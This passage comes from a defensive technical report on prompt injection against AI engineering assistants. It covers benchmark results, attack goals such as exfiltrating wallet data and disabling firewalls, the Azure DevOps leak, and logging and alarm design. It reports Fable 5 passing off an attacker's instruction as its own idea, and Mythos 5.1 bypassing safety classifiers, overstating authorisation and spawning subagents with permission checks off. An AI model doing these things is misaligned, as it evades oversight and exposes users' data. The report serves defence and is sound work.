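The order at the top is less certain. Every rate on the leaderboard is a whole number of successes out of 210, with five for Gemini 4 Carbon and 21 for Fable 5.2. That gap is probably real, but the gap of five successes between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 could easily be chance. If the 210 attempts are 42 cases tried five times each, the true margins of error are wider than the published ones, because the repeats aren't independent.

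Opus 5 scored 0% in a browser, 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark and 10.0% on PromptArmor's, where the attacker had fewer attempts than on Gray Swan's. All three scores can be correct, because the tasks, the attacks and possibly the safeguards differ. PromptArmor also set out to build a benchmark that the best models would sometimes fail, since it considers the attacks in older benchmarks outdated. It sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to find a high number. But real attackers also discard what doesn't work, and for a company deciding how much to trust an assistant, PromptArmor's 10% deserves more attention than the developer's 0%.

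Another security vendor, Reco, describes a single failure that closely resembles unauthorised tool calls in engineering tools. Reco gave Fable 5 access to sales records and standing instructions to treat their text as passive data, never follow instructions in it, and flag any injection attempt. A note in one record told the agent to look up a deal with a different company. Fable 5 made the query, which was unrelated to the user's task, and explained that it was checking for an existing deal so that the user wouldn't "step on" it.

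Fable 5 presented the attacker's instruction as its own helpful idea. This is a useful warning, because a developer whose assistant "quickly checks" another project's tickets before answering might welcome the extra step. However, a single example can't show how often this happens, and the call only read data.

### LivePI: one agent, five models

Tests of a model alone leave out most of the software a company installs. In LivePI (May 2026), Zhao and colleagues tested different models inside the same software, OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their accounts. OpenClaw reads files, installs code from repositories and runs commands, as many coding assistants do, though it isn't an engineering assistant.

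The agent ran on a rented Linux server with a live browser and test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram. It also had a folder of made-up private files and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small real balance. The researchers planted attacks in seven places: the three chat services, email, a local to-do file, public code repositories, and tutorials on Gist, GitHub's service for sharing short pieces of text and code. The attacks had five goals:

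- find wallet information in the agent's files and email it out
- switch off the firewall and automatic security updates
- download and run the attacker's script
- email a summary of the private inbox to a stranger
- transfer cryptocurrency

The twelve techniques included adding the harmful step to the end of an ordinary checklist and inventing a record of approvals. The researchers used the model GPT-5.3 to judge each run. Where a goal had a concrete effect, they also checked for it, for example in the sent mail, transaction records or security settings.

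The table combines the three chat services. Its last row is calculated from the others.

| Where the attack was | Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15 cases) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local file (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
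| Gist tutorial (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All 169 cases | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| All except group chat (154) | 1.9% | 8.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 22.7% |

Group chat is the clearest case of a fault in the product, which a better model would not have fixed. OpenClaw labelled strangers' messages as the user's own, so an attacker who had never been paired with the agent and couldn't message it privately could still give it orders in the group.

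The differences in the email and local-file rows come from the models, since the software handled the text the same way each time. Excluding group chat, GPT-5.3-Codex was about ten times as likely as Opus 4.6 to carry out an attack. GLM-5 did as well as Kimi K2.5 on email but carried out half of the attacks in the local file, so a team that tested only email would have thought the two models equally safe.

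Code repositories are a special case because the attacker put the harmful behaviour into code that the agent fetched, installed or imported while doing a legitimate task. This is close to an ordinary supply-chain attack, and a model could fall for it without obeying any planted instruction. The row's four cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that these attacks need more testing before anyone lets an assistant install packages unattended.

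The researchers then added two layers of defence to OpenClaw. The first searches incoming text for known patterns, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions or reveal secrets, and only produces a warning. The second examines each proposed tool call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It uses fixed rules based on the tool, the arguments, any warnings from the first layer, and whether the session has already taken in suspicious text. Zhao and colleagues added seven of their own rules to the standard ones, covering wallet credentials, for example.

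This defence stopped all 169 attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex without any retraining, using rules written for this benchmark. Without the defence, 46 had succeeded. However, the researchers counted a call held for human review as a stopped attack, and a tired user who approved one might have let the attack through. They also tested the defence with only one model, so it is unclear how well it would work with the others.

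All five models are at least a generation old. The newest models would probably be better at resisting injections in email and files, but a model has little chance of detecting that someone else wrote a message labelled as the user's.

### Seven development assistants in November 2025

There is less evidence about assistants made for software engineers. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard used four tool-poisoning attacks to test seven assistants: Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI and Langflow (*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, 2026).

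Cursor failed all four tests, and Cline failed the one that tried to make the assistant run a remote script. Several of the other applications were safe only because the model refused to make the call; nothing in the application would have stopped it. None of the seven systematically checked tool descriptions.

The researchers assessed six security features in each product:

- static validation, which examines a tool's definition before the assistant uses it
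- parameter visibility, which lets the user see the arguments of a call
- detection of injected instructions
- warnings to the user
- sandboxing, which runs tools in an isolated environment
- audit logging, which keeps a record of what the tools did

They also gave each product a risk rating based on published vulnerability reports and its known defences. They rated Claude Desktop and Claude Code low to medium, Gemini CLI medium, Cursor and Continue medium to high, and Cline high. Langflow, a visual tool for assembling AI applications, ranged from low to high because its risk depends heavily on what the user builds. The ratings matched the test results only roughly, as Cline had the highest risk rating but Cursor was the one that failed every test.

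As a defence, Cursor showed each terminal command and waited for the user to approve it with a click. Huang and colleagues think click fatigue undermines this, because a user facing a long queue of edits may just press "Approve All". They also describe an earlier flaw, MCPoison, which let an attacker change an MCP configuration after a user had approved it once, and then run code on the user's machine at any time.

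The results describe those products as they were a year ago. Suppliers have since changed both the applications and the models, and Google has retired Gemini CLI. The results aren't enough reason to rule out Cursor or trust Claude Code today. Four pass-or-fail tests also can't measure a success rate. If an attack works one time in five, the product will still appear to pass a single run 80% of the time. The attacks all came through tool descriptions, so the tests provide little evidence of how these assistants would have handled a poisoned ticket.

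The finding about refusals will probably stay valid longer than the scores. Cursor, Cline and Continue all let users choose among models. If only the model's refusal prevents an unauthorised tool call, a developer who switches to a cheaper model for routine work may remove that protection without changing any security setting.

### A resistant model and a resistant product

A model is resistant if it rarely follows planted instructions, and a product is resistant if it rarely carries out unauthorised tool calls, even when its model has followed a planted instruction. A resistant model helps make a product resistant, but a company can have either without the other.

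In OpenClaw's group chat, a resistant model ran inside a weak product. In NetInjectBench, described earlier, small models were fooled by most attacks but still changed nothing, because ordinary code checked each change against a separate record. For an engineering tool, a weak model behind such a check is usually better than a resistant model in a weak product, at least for actions such as releasing software. This is because the company can inspect a policy check and knows when someone changes it, but can't do either with a hosted model's training.

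A product may not use one model throughout. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and differ mainly in their safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. In earlier versions of Fable, such safeguards passed tasks that a classifier flagged as risky to an older model, as the developer paddo (2026) describes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. After Fable 5 returned to the market in July, users complained that it had become less capable, and the cause was a classifier handing some of the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

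According to paddo, every successful attack in the Fable 5.1 card's tests ran on the fallback model. If so, the card's attack success rates depend on how often the safeguards switch to that model. Engineering work could trigger the safeguards more often than most work, because build scripts and vulnerability reports can look like hacking. Paddo also says Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a command-line benchmark because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. A company that has approved Fable for its pipelines should also test whichever model takes over and check whether its logs record the switch.

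Anthropic attributes its best results to the whole product. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes the company's Boris Cherny, who says the attack success rate for Opus 5 falls to "~0" when three things are combined: the model's training, probes that look for injections, and Auto Mode, a Claude Code setting that handles many permission decisions without asking the user. That may well be right for Claude Code, but a company that connects Opus 5 to its own ticket system gets the trained model and has to check whether it also has the probes or Auto Mode.

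A capable model can also get around the product's controls. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found rare cases where it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, the small programs that approve or refuse an action. Sometimes it overstated what the user had authorised. In a very few cases it started subagents, or helper copies, with permission checks turned off. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. No attacker was involved, and the model was trying to finish its user's task. But an assistant that will bypass a broken check to finish an honest task might also bypass one to finish a task planted by an attacker. The check should therefore run where the assistant can't edit it or switch it off, and it should refuse the call if it breaks.

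The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. This result comes from a general behavioural audit rather than an injection test, but the trait is still a weakness in an assistant that reads tickets, because anyone can write in a ticket that a manager has approved the change.

### A low success rate over many attempts

If the 0.41% reported for Fable 5 is the chance that any one attempt works, and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. At Opus 4.8's 2.09%, the chance would be almost 99%. A fivefold reduction in the success rate per attempt would therefore reduce this attacker's overall chance of success by less than half.

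Real attempts aren't independent, as CAISI's repeated attacks showed. Opus 4.6's screen-use results fit the same pattern. The attack success rate started at 17.8% and had reached only 78.6% after 200 attempts, so some scenarios evidently resisted every attempt. A company can't tell from an average whether its own assistant resembles those scenarios or the ones where attacks succeeded.

Attackers can also try many targets instead of one target many times, so an attack can succeed somewhere even when the risk to any single company looks negligible. If an attacker sent a fake error report to each of the 2,388 organisations that Tenet found exposed, every organisation asked an assistant about it, and 0.41% of the assistants obeyed, about ten organisations would be compromised.

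The number of attempts an attacker gets depends partly on how the company sets up the assistant and the project. If the assistant starts automatically whenever anyone opens an issue, strangers can try as often as they like. A maintainer could instead start it by hand for first-time contributors, which takes one click and makes a run of 200 attempts much harder to hide. In a private project, an attacker needs an account, and every failed attempt carries that account's name.

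This won't limit attackers who practise elsewhere. Anyone can pay for access to the same hosted model, and an open-source project's workflow files often show which assistant it uses and how. The unnamed actor that Microsoft observed in June was apparently doing something similar on a copy of a documentation project. The published success rate for a first attempt therefore understates the risk to a target that an attacker has prepared for, because the attacker may already have made the other 199 attempts on their own copy.

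## What must be recorded to make an unauthorised tool call visible?

Suppose a developer called Novak asks an assistant to review pull request 312. The description contains a planted instruction, as in the Azure DevOps attack, and the assistant follows it by copying a password from a restricted wiki page into its review comment. The code host's audit log will show that Novak added a comment to pull request 312 at 14:03. Nothing in that entry is wrong, because the comment came from Novak's account, which has permission to comment, and Novak had asked for comments.

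If the log records reads, it may also show that Novak's account opened the wiki page, but Novak opens wiki pages every day. Even if the assistant had its own account, the comment would look normal, because a review assistant is supposed to comment on pull requests. To see the leak, an investigator has to compare what the assistant had read with what it wrote.

### A complete record of one call

An event record is the stored log entry for one tool call. For Novak's comment it could look like this (all the values are invented):

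| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time and session | 22 July, 14:03:22 UTC; session 7c1 |
| User's request | "Review pull request 312" |
| User, assistant and credential | Novak; code-review assistant; Novak's token for the code host |
| Client and server versions | Assistant 4.2; code-host MCP server 1.9 |
| Tool and fingerprint of its description | Add pull request comment; 5be0…, same as the reviewed version |
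| Arguments | Pull request 312; full text of the comment, with a password replaced by the marker SECRET-a41f |
| What the assistant had read, with source labels | Novak's request (user); description and code of pull request 312 (outside contributor, untrusted); wiki page containing SECRET-a41f (Payments project, restricted) |
| Policy decision | Ask a person, because comments need confirmation |
| What the approver saw | Tool name and the first 80 characters of the comment; Novak pressed "Allow" after two seconds |
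| Target and change | Pull request 312; comment 8841 added, visible to all contributors |
| Result | Success; fingerprint c93d… |
| Preceding call | Read wiki page in Payments, 14:03:17 |

The record shows that the assistant read a page from a project Novak hadn't mentioned and commented five seconds later, and that the page and the comment contain the same password.

The logging software computes the marker from the password and a secret key. The same password always gives the same marker, so an investigator can follow the password without seeing it. An ordinary hash would be unsafe for a short password, since anyone with access to the log could hash likely guesses and look for a match. However, MITRE D3FEND's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* warns that attackers can encode sensitive information in a tool's arguments, and an encoded password would probably get no marker. The log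 should therefore keep the rest of the comment word for word.

The hardest field to get right is the list of what the assistant had read. It should cover the whole session, because an instruction planted in one ticket may take effect several requests later. It should also link to the exact text the API returned, including hidden comments, because the attacker can edit the original afterwards. The list should include instruction files and any notes the assistant has saved for later sessions. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends recording the source of every update to an agent's memory. Even a complete list shows only what could have influenced the call, so a person still has to judge what did.

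The fingerprint of the tool description must be computed from the copy the model received. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets clients cache tool lists, and the protocol allows a server to offer different tools to users with different permissions. A security team that asks the server for its tools after an incident may therefore get a different list from the one the model received.

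Names and versions don't reliably identify the client or server involved in a call. Model Context Protocol (2026) now recommends that clients identify themselves on every request and servers in every result, but each supplies its own name, and server names don't have to be unique. Recording the server's address or the hash of its package as well is safer. In *What a real MCP audit trail for tool calls looks like*, Archestra, which sells MCP security software, also wants the log to show whom the access token represents, which service the token is for, and whether the call was made through Cursor or on the command line.

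Without a record of what the approver saw, Novak would appear to have knowingly approved the leak, but the confirmation box cut the comment off before the password. The two-second response is also useful evidence, though as much about the design of the box as about Novak.

The software should write a record for blocked calls too, since a failed attack can still lead the security team to the planted text.

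### Where to make the record

A company can make records at several points between the model and the engineering tool. One is an MCP gateway, a server the company places between its assistants and the MCP servers they use.

| Logging point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant application | The user's request, everything the model read, proposed calls, approvals | What the engineering tool actually changed; assistants the company doesn't know about |
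| MCP gateway | Calls and results that pass through it, policy decisions | Local files, shell commands, calls that bypass it, usually the user's request |
| MCP server | Calls it received, the credential, its own requests to the engineering tool | Other servers, the user's request, the rest of the session |
| Engineering tool | The account, the target, the values before and after | What the assistant had read and why it acted |
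| Operating system and network | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The meaning of an action; the content of encrypted traffic |

Only the assistant application has direct access to both the request and everything the model read. But it often runs on the developer's machine, where an attacker who can run code can interfere with it. A gateway is harder to tamper with, but Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that it can't record planning, retrieval or tool use that stays inside the application. Wang works for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, so the company has no commercial reason to exaggerate this limit.

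A gateway can also record too little of the traffic that does reach it. Under the July revision, every tool call to a remote server carries the tool's name in an HTTP header, so a gateway can log the name without opening the message. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), servers reject a request if the header and the message disagree, so a client can't name one tool in the header and call another. But most arguments are only in the message. A gateway that logged only headers would record that the assistant had added a comment, but not the password in the comment.

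In the agentjacking attack, the attacker's command ran on the developer's computer and never went through a gateway, so a company also needs records from the operating system. Network records would help less against Comment and Control, because all its traffic was with GitHub.

Engineering platforms can differ in whether they record an assistant's actions separately from its user's. Honeycomb, a software monitoring service, evidently can tell them apart, because Model Context Protocol quotes Honeycomb's AI strategy director as saying that agents make nearly 20% of the service's monthly interactive queries. Someone reading a Jira history that shows only a manager's name can't tell whether the manager or the assistant made a change. A team can check its own platform in a few minutes by having the assistant edit a dummy ticket, then reading the ticket's history and the exported audit log, which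 may contain different details.

A company that can log at only two points should probably choose the assistant application and the engineering tool. Together, their logs show what led to the call and what it changed. The company can also compare the two logs. A change made with the assistant's credential but missing from the application's log suggests that someone has stolen the credential or bypassed the logging.

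### Joining the records with a trace identifier

Each logging point produces its own entries, and several calls can happen in the same second under the same account. A trace identifier links the entries that come from the same request. The assistant application generates this identifier, a random number, when Novak submits the request and sends it with every call. Each system that handles a call writes the identifier in its log.

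Model Context Protocol documents where this number goes in an MCP message, using a format from an existing web standard. Model Context Protocol gives this example:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two digits are the format version. The next 32 characters are the trace identifier, which stays the same for every step of the request. The 16 after that identify the step that sent this message, and the final 01 means that the sender may be recording the trace. As the news site PPC Land explains, a single trace can follow a call from the assistant application through the MCP server to whatever the server calls next.

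A trace breaks if one product writes the trace identifier in a field that the next product doesn't read, so products need to agree on the field's name. The standard documents the convention but does not require clients to send an identifier.

The engineering tool may not store the trace identifier even if the MCP server passes it on. In Novak's case, the server gets back the new comment's number, 8841, and can log it next to the trace identifier. An investigator can then match the server's log to the tool's log by comment number instead of guessing from the time.

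An attack may span several requests, but a trace often covers only one. The assistant application should therefore create its own session identifier and include it in every event record. Companies that grouped calls by MCP's session identifier for remote connections also need this replacement, because the July revision removed it. The application should also number the calls itself, because when a server asks the user for more information in the middle of a call, the client resends the call with a new message number, and one action can look like two.

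Many tracing systems keep only a sample of traces, because engineers use them mainly to find slow or failing software. If a company kept a random 10%, it would have a 90% chance of losing the only trace of Novak's comment. Event records for tool calls should be exempt from sampling.

Trace identifiers also prove nothing by themselves, since any client can copy or invent one. Outside MCP servers receive them too, along with a field for extra data called baggage, so baggage shouldn't contain user names or secrets.

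### What agencies and standards ask for

In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data. It asks companies to log every tool call and model call with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. Investigators should be able to follow a sequence of actions across sessions. The NSA also wants the logs sent to the company's SIEM, the system that collects logs and runs alarm rules.

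A hash of the result can show that a stored copy of the wiki page is the one the assistant read. If nobody kept a copy, the hash can't show what was on the page. It also can't show that the assistant copied one line, because the hash of a single line is different from the hash of the whole page.

The NSA wrote this before the July revision, which leaves most of the problem unsolved. Under the specification, clients "SHOULD" log tool usage for audit purposes, but its page on tools doesn't list the fields to record. The revision also deprecated MCP's own logging feature, and Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* confirms that nothing in the protocol replaces it. This is a smaller loss than it sounds, because the feature let servers send log messages to clients, and a dishonest server could have written whatever it liked. According to Model Context Protocol, ordinary logs and OpenTelemetry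 do the job better.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies ask for a record of the information an agent retrieved as well as the tools it used, which goes beyond the NSA's list. They also want human-readable tool results, a log of changes to identities and privileges, and a unified log of exchanges between agents. Neither set of recommendations includes a record of what an approver saw.

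The six agencies also list an agent's internal reasoning among the things to monitor. Any reasoning the model writes out is worth recording, but it is poor evidence of why the model acted. In Reco's test, Fable 5 explained following an attacker's instruction as its own attempt to be helpful.

MITRE ATLAS recommends logging the intermediate steps of an agent's actions, its data access and tool use, its identity and any installation commands. A log of installation commands would have helped in the case where a planted AGENTS.md file told a coding agent to install a malicious package. The ATLAS entry is a short paragraph and doesn't define a record format.

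OpenTelemetry, an open standard for how software reports its activity, comes closest to a common format. Its conventions for AI give shared names to things such as an agent's tool calls. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added details of tool calls and version 1.39 added MCP. The project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang reports that they were still marked "Development" in late August, with no official release. Field names may therefore change, so a company should note which version its software uses and test its searches after every update.

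The default settings are a bigger problem for security teams. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, the event that carries a model's inputs and outputs is optional, as are the definitions of the tools available to the model. A company that turns on telemetry without changing the defaults might learn that the assistant posted a comment and how long that took, but not what the assistant had read.

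The AI company TinyFish also objects that the conventions identify which agent ran but not who authorised it to act or under what limits. This seems right, and the gap reflects the standard's origins in debugging. A company will probably have to add its own fields for source labels, policy decisions and the approver's view. Wang sensibly advises keeping the standard fields alongside any custom ones, so that ordinary tools can still read the records.

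### Keeping the assistant away from its own log

The six agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and has broad write access to a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. An attacker could make the same request through a planted instruction.

They advise giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it. An assistant's actions still have to be logged, so ordinary software around the model should write the records, using a credential that can add entries but can't change or delete them. The model shouldn't write them itself. Manifold's planted instructions told the assistant to leave its actions out of its summary, and a model that obeyed could leave them out of a log too.

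Records should leave the developer's machine immediately. It also helps to write one entry before the call runs and another when it finishes, because malicious code that stops the logging software will then leave a first entry with no second. For actions such as a production release, the policy check should refuse the call if the log can't accept the first entry. Reading a ticket can go ahead without an entry, so that a logging fault doesn't stop everyone's work.

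A chain of hashes can reveal tampering by someone with wider access, such as an administrator. Each record gets a fingerprint that depends on the one before it:

fingerprint of record *n* = hash(record *n* + fingerprint of record *n* − 1)

If each record's fingerprint is calculated from both the record and the previous fingerprint, changing or removing a record breaks every later fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a system that person doesn't control. The chain also can't reveal an entry that was false from the start.

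The log will contain the attacker's text, since it records what the assistant read. If the security team uses an AI model to search the log, that model will also read the planted instructions, so the model should have read-only access and no way to send data out.

### Volume, confidential designs and personal data

The six agencies warn that agent logs can grow very large and that much of their content may be repetitive. Most of the repetition occurs because the application resends the whole conversation after every tool call.

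A rough calculation suggests that a company can manage this. If 500 engineers each give an assistant 20 tasks a day, and each task takes seven calls, the company has 70,000 calls to record. The sizes per call are assumptions:

| What the company keeps | Per call | Per day | Per year of 250 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short event record | 4 KB | 280 MB | 70 GB |
| The record and any text the model hadn't already read | 20 KB | 1.4 GB | 350 GB |
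| The model's entire input every time | 200 KB | 14 GB | 3.5 TB |

The middle option loses almost nothing, because the software stores each document once, under its hash, and later records refer to that hash. Many SIEM products charge by the amount of data they take in, so it makes sense to send them only the short records and keep the documents in cheaper storage.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends a similar split for production systems with large or sensitive content. The content goes to external storage with its own access controls, and the trace holds a reference to it. Software can upload the content even when sampling would discard the trace. The page still listed a common format for the references as future work, so each company has to choose its own.

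Confidentiality is harder to manage than volume. A central log that stores everything the assistant reads will soon combine text from projects the company deliberately keeps apart, including unreleased designs, customers' bug reports and the Payments wiki page. Anyone who can search the log could read material they couldn't open in the original system. The content store should therefore follow each source project's access rules, with a separate, recorded procedure for investigators who need wider access.

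Sensitive data should be masked before a record leaves the machine, although software that recognises passwords won't recognise a confidential drawing. TrueFoundry's gateway can omit inputs and outputs from the data it exports to other monitoring services. A company that uses this option needs to keep its own copy of them to examine after an attack.

The records also contain personal data about the engineers, including what they asked and how quickly they clicked "Allow". Many countries restrict how employers may monitor staff, and OpenTelemetry leaves it to the company to decide how long to keep the records, where to store them and what legal basis to rely on. If managers used approval times to rank engineers, the engineers would have a reason to switch to an assistant that isn't logged.

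The company can delete the content earlier than the records. If the chain of hashes covers only the short records, deleting an old document doesn't break it. Keeping the content of ordinary tickets and logs for a few months may be enough. For changes to released engineering data, the company should keep the event record and the source text for as long as it keeps the requirement's own change history, because a wrong torque value may go unnoticed until a bolt fails years later.

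## Which events should raise an alarm, and what should follow?

The 500-engineer company in the last section's example logs 70,000 tool calls a day, far more than anyone can read, so it needs alarm rules. These are searches that its SIEM runs on new records, notifying a person when something matches. An alarm comes too late for the most damaging calls, because an assistant can leak a password seconds after reading it. The policy check has to hold those calls until someone approves them.

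### Six rules and what else triggers them

| Alarm rule | Why it is suspicious | Legitimate activity that also triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text, then a write: the assistant reads untrusted content, then changes or sends something | Most injections do their damage in this order | Reading a contributor's pull request and posting a review |
| Unnamed project: a call goes to a project the user didn't mention | Attackers want access to projects they can't reach themselves | Tracing a bug into a shared library |
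| Action beyond the task: the assistant approves, merges or runs a pipeline when the user asked it only to read | The user didn't ask for the action | Rerunning a test to see whether a build failure was a fluke |
| Changed tools: a new MCP server or a changed tool description | The new text may contain instructions | A supplier's routine update |
| Repeated blocks: the policy check refuses several calls in a row | A fooled assistant may try one route after another | An expired token that makes every call fail |
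| Secret or new destination in a call's arguments | Data may be leaving the company | Replacing an old password, or sending a file to a new supplier |

On its own, the rule about outside text would raise an alarm on nearly every code review. It is more useful for deciding how urgent another alarm is. For example, if the assistant starts a pipeline run after reading only the user's request, the run is probably a mistake. If it has just read a stranger's pull request, someone should investigate the run immediately.

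To recognise an unnamed project, the software has to know which projects the request covers. "Review pull request 312" makes that clear, but "find out why our builds are slow" doesn't. The company can avoid some false alarms by also allowing the projects listed as dependencies on the main branch.

Comparing the assistant's plan with what it did can reveal actions beyond the task. *BekchiAI* (2026) describes a monitoring platform that lists any tools an agent used but had not planned to use. The assistant has to make the plan before it reads untrusted content, or the plan may already include the planted instruction. Debugging will still cause false alarms, because developers and assistants change their plans after reading a log.

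A change to a tool's description should raise an alarm because later signs can be very faint. In the poisoned invoice service described earlier, the data went to a server the company had already approved, so a rule about new destinations would have missed it. Microsoft (2026) warns that default configurations may not raise an alert, because every action is within the agent's normal range. The changed description is a better warning, and it comes before any data has left. Calls to that tool should wait until someone has read the new description.

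The NSA wants MCP logs to help detect repeated requests and authorisation failures. Three different forbidden calls in one session are more worrying than one call retried three times. The company should also count blocked calls by who wrote the text the assistant had read, because an attacker who tries a different wording in each of ten tickets might cause only one blocked call per session.

A decoy makes the rule about secrets more precise. If the company puts a fake password on a restricted wiki page, almost nobody has a good reason to send it anywhere. But copying the whole page to a new wiki, even for a good reason, would still set off the alarm.

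### Rules from Splunk, Elastic and Microsoft

Splunk and Elastic, which both sell SIEM systems, have published detection rules for AI assistants. Splunk released the five rules in *Suspicious MCP Activities* in February 2026, along with an add-on for reading MCP logs. Four are hunting rules, which don't raise alerts but help analysts who are already looking for something.

Of these, only Splunk's *MCP Prompt Injection* alerts someone. It searches for seven fixed phrases and markers, so it is unlikely to catch an injected instruction that is worded differently. Splunk warns that security tests and training material will also trigger it.

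Splunk's *MCP Github Suspicious Operation* rule is closer to engineering work. It flags code searches for words such as "password", changes to branch protection, and edits to workflow files. It also flags reading package.json, a file found in nearly every JavaScript project, and searching the issue tracker for the word "bug". A coding assistant could easily do both during routine work. But none of the rule's patterns covers approving or merging a pull request, starting a workflow, or posting a comment. The rule also doesn't check the order of events, so it could miss almost all of a GitHub version of the Azure DevOps attack.

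Splunk's *When AI Tools Turn Against You* acknowledges that malicious and harmless instructions to an MCP server are often identical. The only difference may be what the assistant read beforehand, so this context matters.

Both the GitHub rule and the phrase rule are off by default. Once switched on, they run every hour and search events from 10 to 70 minutes earlier, so they would not examine Novak's 14:03 comment until 15:00. Splunk suggests running the GitHub rule every 5 to 15 minutes, but the delay would still be at least 10 minutes unless the company also changed the search window.

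Elastic's rules cover the developer's machine. *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* detects changes to the files that control which MCP servers and plugins an assistant loads. Codex made such a change in the AGENTS.md attack when it registered a malicious server in its own configuration, but a rule about unusual programs may not fire when Codex edits its own settings. *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* covers AI tools that open sensitive files, and *Update v8.19.27* introduced a rule for coding agents that start with their permission checks bypassed. The rules in *Update v8.19.12* flag connections to unusual or suspicious domains, which would not help against Comment and Control.

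Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, can take in Microsoft 365 Copilot activity logs through a preview connector, and Microsoft says customers can build their own rules using those logs.

Splunk lists typical false alarms for its rules but gives no rates, and Elastic labels the noise from its configuration rule "medium". A company can measure its own false-alarm rate by running each rule over a few weeks of old records before letting it send alerts to anyone's phone.

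### The rules applied to the Azure DevOps attack

The table follows the sequence of steps requested in Manifold's planted text. In the table, outside text raises an alarm's priority but does not trigger an alarm on its own.

| What the assistant does | Which rule fires | What has happened by the time an alarm arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the pull request description | None | The planted instructions are in the model's context |
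| Approves the pull request (the published accounts don't confirm this call) | Action beyond the task | The attacker's code has a reviewer's approval |
| Runs the release pipeline in Payments | Action beyond the task; unnamed project | A production release is under way |
| Reads the wiki page in Payments | Unnamed project | The secrets are in the model's context |
| Posts the comment | Secret in arguments | The attacker can read the secrets |
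| Writes its summary | None, because this isn't a tool call | The developer believes the review was routine |

If there was an approval, it triggers the first alarm; otherwise the pipeline run does. By then the release has started. The policy check should therefore have held the pipeline run, and also the approval if the assistant had a tool for giving one. Pausing the session at that point would also have prevented the wiki read and the comment.

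An attacker who wanted only the secrets could skip the approval and the release. The wiki read would then raise the first alarm, but holding every read outside the named project would interrupt much legitimate work. The check should hold the comment instead, because the comment would send restricted text to people who can't open the original page.

The developer can usually decide on a held tool call fastest, because they know best whether they asked for a release. If the developer refuses the call, the security team should get an alarm. A second person should confirm a production release, in case someone else is using the developer's account.

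In April, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview in which its Defender security software evaluates an agent's actions before they run and can block them. The newsletter writer rodtrent recommends leaving the default audit rule on, blocking only clear threats at first, and adding more blocking rules as confidence grows. The feature covers tool calls routed through Microsoft's Agent 365 service, so it would probably not have covered a coding assistant on a developer's machine that used the local Azure DevOps server.

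### Learning what normal behaviour looks like

A company can have software learn how its assistants normally behave and flag anything unusual, instead of relying on fixed rules. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes one way to do this. Over a moving window of 20 events, the software measures how often the assistant uses each tool, how varied the arguments are, and how the calls are spaced in time. It then calculates how far these figures are from their usual values, relative to their normal variation. Manifold's attack needed only a handful of calls, which might not change the figures much.

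*Agent-Sentry* (2026) is stricter. It starts from known legitimate runs, records whether each argument came from the user, a trusted source or an untrusted one, and blocks calls that don't fit the baseline. Code reviews have probably never included a production release, so this baseline has a good chance of stopping one. It may also stop the first legitimate use of a new tool.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that detection tuned to normal behaviour can miss an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity. The attacker's actions look normal until someone confirms that something is wrong.

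*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared attack detectors that used different information about tool calls. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen attacked session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 50%. A detector that used only tool names, a hash of the arguments and the length of each response scored 64%, while one that used the text of the arguments and responses scored 92%. A company that logs only tool names would therefore have little information for detecting attacks.

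Even with the full text, Zavrak's detector caught only 21 of the 57 attacks that changed nothing except a call's arguments, as an attack that set a wrong bolt torque would. The overall score may also overstate the detector's performance. All the attacks targeted one model, while the clean sessions came from eight, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise that model's writing.

Learned detectors also transfer poorly. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, and tested them on recorded AgentDojo runs. All scored between 47% and 52%, no better than guessing. One scored 99.6% when trained and tested within AgentDojo, but nearly all the successful attacks there contain one of five fixed phrases. Some detectors also relied on a superficial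 feature of tool results that an attacker can change, and changing it cut one detector's catch rate from 77% to 3%.

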